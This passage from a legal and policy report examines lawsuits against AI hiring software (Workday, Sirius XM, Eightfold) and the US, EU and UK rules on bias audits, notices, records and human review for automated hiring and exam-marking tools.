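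Some of the gaps may be the fault of the plaintiffs' lawyers. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), issued in January, Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but hadn't subpoenaed any of them. Lin postponed the deadline for requesting class certification, which had been two days away.

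### Workday's filings of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny summarises Workday's main arguments. Lin has not ruled on any of them.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people who joined the collective. Applicants don't belong in the collective if their prospective employer had turned the features off. In their declarations, the plaintiffs named 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that hadn't. By that count, fewer than one in five employers used the AI, though the share of applications it scored may be different.

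Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only about 8% of applications lead to an offer, nearly everyone gets a rejection or silence wherever they apply. A tool that cut older applicants' chances from 8% to 6% would do real harm without noticeably changing what they reported. Detecting that harm would require counting passes and failures by age at both kinds of employer.

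The plaintiffs don't appear to have such a count. Workday says that the data they obtained contains no ages, that their expert therefore didn't analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the age claim currently lacks direct evidence of the disparity and its cause, two of the three elements of disparate impact.

It may still be possible to prove age discrimination without applicants' birth dates. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years or work experience as proxies for age when identifying people to notify, and an expert could use the same proxies to compare scores. An expert with access to the software could also run a paired test that varies only the graduation year, which requires no data on applicants' real ages.

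Workday's remaining arguments are about whether the claims belong together. It says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. In 2025 Lin treated two questions as having common answers, namely how the system works and how far employers' preferences drive its results. She will now examine the evidence more strictly.

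Both motions are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) still gave that date on 25 November. If Workday wins, the people who joined would have to pursue their age claims individually. Few could afford to, and each would have to show that the software had scored their application.

### Sirius XM and Eightfold

In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, the defendant is the employer. Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker, sued the broadcaster in federal court in Michigan in August 2025 after applying for about 150 of its jobs. He alleges that its screening software, supplied by iCIMS, used applicants' schools, past employers and postcodes as proxies for race. He claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

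Suing the employer avoids the question of whether the supplier is an agent, and one company should hold the records of all the applications. But a single weakness in Harper's résumé, or a single criterion in the software, could explain all 150 rejections by one employer, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. He would also have to show that the software used the proxies.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold do not need to prove discrimination. Two job seekers brought the suit in California in January 2026, mainly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background reports on job applicants as well as credit reports. They allege that Eightfold secretly collected personal information from unverified outside sources and used it to rank candidates by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its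 customers provide. The case was ongoing in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

If Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports, employers need an applicant's permission to obtain them and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of them. She could then dispute any errors. Eightfold can argue that it processes information for employers and doesn't supply reports about people. The law also lets reporting agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" from people who ask to see their files, and this exception might cover match scores. Even so, the employer would still have to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

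A win for the job seekers could give applicants proof that a system scored them and of what the score was, which few of the 15,000 people in the Workday case appear to have. It wouldn't establish that any score was biased.

### The burden of proof in the European Union

In a US disparate-treatment case, once the claimant has made an initial case, the employer usually has to state a legitimate reason for the rejection. It doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason, and the burden of proving discrimination stays with the claimant. EU discrimination law is more favourable to claimants. If an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

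Those facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied for a software developer job at the German company Speech Design in 2006. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised again soon after and rejected her a second time. She alleged discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job.

In *Meister* (C-415/10, April 2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the advertised requirements has no right under the discrimination directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But it added that a national court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information at all as one factor in presuming discrimination. The national court should also consider whether the applicant was clearly qualified and whether the employer invited her to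 an interview.

Despite the ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 because she hadn't shown enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refuses to disclose a score therefore takes a legal risk, but the refusal doesn't prove discrimination and may not even shift the burden of proof.

An older ruling may be more useful against opaque software. In *Danfoss* (1989), the same court considered a Danish pay system so obscure that employees couldn't tell why some earned more than others. It held that if women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system wasn't discriminatory. By analogy, an applicant who showed that a secret scoring system passed far fewer older people might not have to explain how it worked. She would still need the pass rates, and unless a law requires their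 publication, usually only the employer or its supplier can calculate them.

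## What laws and regulators require

New York City requires employers to publish pass rates for the groups their hiring software scores, except age groups. Elsewhere, lawmakers have required notices, reasons or records, or have made employers liable for discriminatory results. Any of these rules can help an applicant without revealing which detail lowered her score.

### New York City's bias audits

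New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor finds the share of each group that the tool selected and computes the adverse impact ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, everyone above the median counts as selected. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. These three rows come from the city's own example:

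| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, the customary threshold for a warning, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The gap of 10 percentage points between white and Black men is not large enough for a warning, although chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.4% of the time. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the figures but sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

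The audit would miss age discrimination because the city took its categories from a federal workforce report that covers only sex and race or ethnicity. Suppose a tool rejects everyone over 55. If they make up a fifth of the applicants in every group and would otherwise pass as often as anyone else, each group loses a fifth of its passes, and the ratios between the groups' pass rates stay the same. The audit could miss a penalty for nationality or disability in the same way.

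The audit rule covers only tools in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. The age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly programmed wouldn't have needed an audit, because a person had chosen both. The rule also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a match score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is therefore exempt.

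Using the median as the cut-off can also miss bias at the cut-offs employers use. Many employers interview only the top few per cent, and in the Texas teaching audit the direction of the racial gap depended on the cut-off. The auditor may also pool data from several employers, which could hide a bias that appears only with one employer's prompt or settings.

### How the city enforces the law

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the law's definition, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

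In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (2024-N-6) of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

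The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. One company may account for several of these.

The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because the department relies mostly on complaints made through a hotline that misdirected them.

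### What employers must tell applicants

New York City employers must give notice at least ten business days before using an automated tool, but a statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. The city's rule explicitly allows employers not to provide an alternative, although DLA Piper describes this provision as a right to opt out.

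Connecticut will require employers that deploy an automated tool for employment decisions on or after 1 October 2027 to give written notice before the decision (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). The notice must state the tool's trade name and the categories and sources of personal data it will process, and explain how the tool will assess that data. Employers may withhold trade secrets if they say that they are doing so. The governor signed the act, Senate Bill 5, on 27 May 2026 (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*, 2026).

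A notice like this would show whose applications the software scored, a question that has troubled the Workday plaintiffs. It would be less useful for detecting whether a hidden cue affected a score. An employer could truthfully write that the tool assesses "education history", and an applicant would learn that the tool may have received her graduation year, but not whether it counted against her.

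An older Connecticut rule bars employers from asking for an applicant's age, date of birth, or dates of school attendance or graduation on an initial application, unless the job or another law requires it. This is the clearest example in these laws of keeping a proxy for age away from the scorer. However, the rule restricts only what employers ask for, so the scorer could still see a graduation year on a résumé the applicant uploads.

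In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since 1 January 2026 to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment, or to "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" (quoted in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers’ Use of AI*, Pearlman, Slowik and Young, 2024). An employer might argue that it used the zip code to estimate the commute, but the ban on discriminatory effects could still apply if the effect was discriminatory.

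Illinois also requires notice, but the law doesn't specify what the notice must contain. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced draft rules in May. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the rules would have required employers to describe how they use the tool and what kinds of data it considers. The department withdrew the draft within weeks, saying it needed to work with other state agencies. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that employers still have to give notice, with little guidance on what to write.

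### Reasons and human review in Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The state first delayed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026), and the replacement moved it to 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies mainly on disclosure.

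The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers both employment and access to education. Its definition includes any technology that computes a score, ranking or recommendation from personal data, so unlike New York's it could cover a simple age cut-off. The law applies only if the software materially influenced the decision. It would normally cover a college that used software to help choose its students, but probably not a teacher who used a chatbot to mark homework, since one homework mark seldom decides anyone's access to education.

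Within 30 days, a rejected applicant must receive a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

Nothing in this list requires the employer to explain why her score was low. The law requires that any human reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but it doesn't give the applicant the same right. The state attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules could give applicants more information.

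The applicant may also correct inaccurate personal data, though not a score or prediction, and may ask for a "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the underlying evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not "default to the system output", as participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues largely did. An employer could easily train and appoint a reviewer, but would find it much harder to show that the reviewer doesn't simply follow the software.

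### Records that would allow a rerun

A tester can rerun a decision only if someone has kept the inputs, prompt and settings. Colorado requires employers and developers to keep records for at least three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance with the law. These may include version identifiers and logs of changes. The law doesn't mention prompts or individual scores. A version identifier is also of limited use once the developer has shut that version down.

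California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including inputs and outputs. A claimant who obtained these records in a lawsuit would have much of what she needs for a paired test, provided someone could still run the model. The regulations also define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which could cover a graduation year, a women's college or a surname.

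Separate California privacy regulations give applicants rights to notice and to information about the logic of a decision. The regulations apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely review each case can avoid them. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The table compares the four states.

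| State | Applies from | Proxies named | Records under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 (employment rules); 1 January 2027 (privacy rules on existing systems) | Any characteristic closely correlated with a protected one | Four years |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Zip codes | No period set |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 (liability); 1 October 2027 (notices) | Dates of school attendance and graduation, on initial application forms | No period set |
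| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | None | Three years |

### Liability for the result

A liability rule gives employers a reason to check whether their software responds to cues about an applicant's background. Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying that software made the decision. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded.

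Employers that want credit for testing will have to show someone the results, which could put pressure on companies that keep their tests confidential, as Workday has done. But employers with bad results still have good reason not to disclose them.

Colorado's law confirms that both the employer and the developer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination law, with fault divided between them. A claimant would therefore have less need to argue, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, that a supplier counts as an employer's agent. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended, and neither side can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

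In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, so applicants can't sue under them. In Colorado, employers usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the attorney general is unlikely to check many notices unprompted, and New York City's experience suggests that complaints won't make up for the lack of checks.

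### US federal policy

In January 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website after President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI policy. The guidance included a 2023 document that explained how to check a selection tool for disparate impact and warned that an employer could be responsible for a tool designed by a supplier. Removing the guidance didn't change the law, but it left employers with less official advice on how to follow it.

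After the President's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the EEOC decided that by the end of September it would close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money, which include most schools and universities. Pupils already couldn't sue under those regulations, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals had no right to do so, but the repeal ended the prospect that the department would act for them.

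The administration argues that disparate-impact liability treats unequal results as evidence of discrimination even when nobody intended to discriminate, and so pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Civil rights groups reply that intent is often impossible to prove and that a neutral-looking test can exclude people just as effectively as an openly discriminatory one. Their reply is especially strong for trained models, whose results may not reflect any identifiable person's intent. The administration's concern also has some basis. Most newer models in the fourteen-model audit slightly favoured Black applicants, possibly because developers overcorrected, and a developer under pressure to equalise pass rates might increase that bias.

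The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December the President ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said that state laws created a patchwork of fifty different regimes, and it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results. Critics answered that Congress had passed nothing to replace the state laws, and that a president can't cancel them by order.

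The argument about false results has some merit against a rule that requires equal pass rates, since groups of applicants may differ in relevant ways. It is much weaker against a paired test, which checks whether identical applications get different scores under different names. If they do, removing the difference doesn't require a false result for either applicant.

Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over Colorado's original law, and Holland & Knight (2026) write that the law's replacement followed months of legal and political pressure. The suit was still pending when the governor signed the new law in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the January start.

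### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies most of the scorers described so far as high-risk. The category includes education systems that decide on admission or evaluate learning outcomes, which covers essay marking, and employment systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

Providers of these systems must examine their training data for possible bias, design the systems so that a person can oversee them, and build in automatic logging. The employer or school must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them. Six months is short for someone who learns of a possible bias only after a year of rejections, and the logs need not contain everything needed to rerun a decision.

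These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so someone rejected in 2026 may not be able to rely on them.

Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision". An employer might respond by passing on the model's stated reasons, which could be accurate but omit the cue that changed the result.

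The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a company that sells match scores for job applicants could be making the decision if employers rarely depart from those scores, even if the company argues that it produces only a score and the employer decides.

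The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. It suggested that it might be adequate to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

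That is close to a paired test on one person's file. If the same reasoning applies to hiring, an applicant could ask what her score would have been with a later graduation year. She would have to think of the right cue to ask about, and with an LLM the employer would have to run each version many times to give a reliable answer. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

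Exam candidates can also normally ask to see their written answers and the examiner's comments. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, December 2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland, that both are personal data. Comments that a model writes on an essay would presumably count too. Norway's data protection authority relied on EU data protection law when it objected to the use of school records in the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades.

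### Exam regulators

In a 2024 policy paper, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explained why it does not allow AI to be the only marker. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it was concerned that AI could introduce bias and inaccuracy and make it unclear how a mark was reached. Exam boards may still use AI to support markers or check their work.

Teachers mark some coursework before it reaches the exam board. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main UK boards, lets teachers use AI to help, but they must read the whole piece and decide the mark themselves.

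As with human review in hiring, the rule probably works best if the teacher decides on a mark before seeing the software's. A large difference between the two independent marks would give the school a reason to look again, though it wouldn't show whether the pupil's background was the cause.
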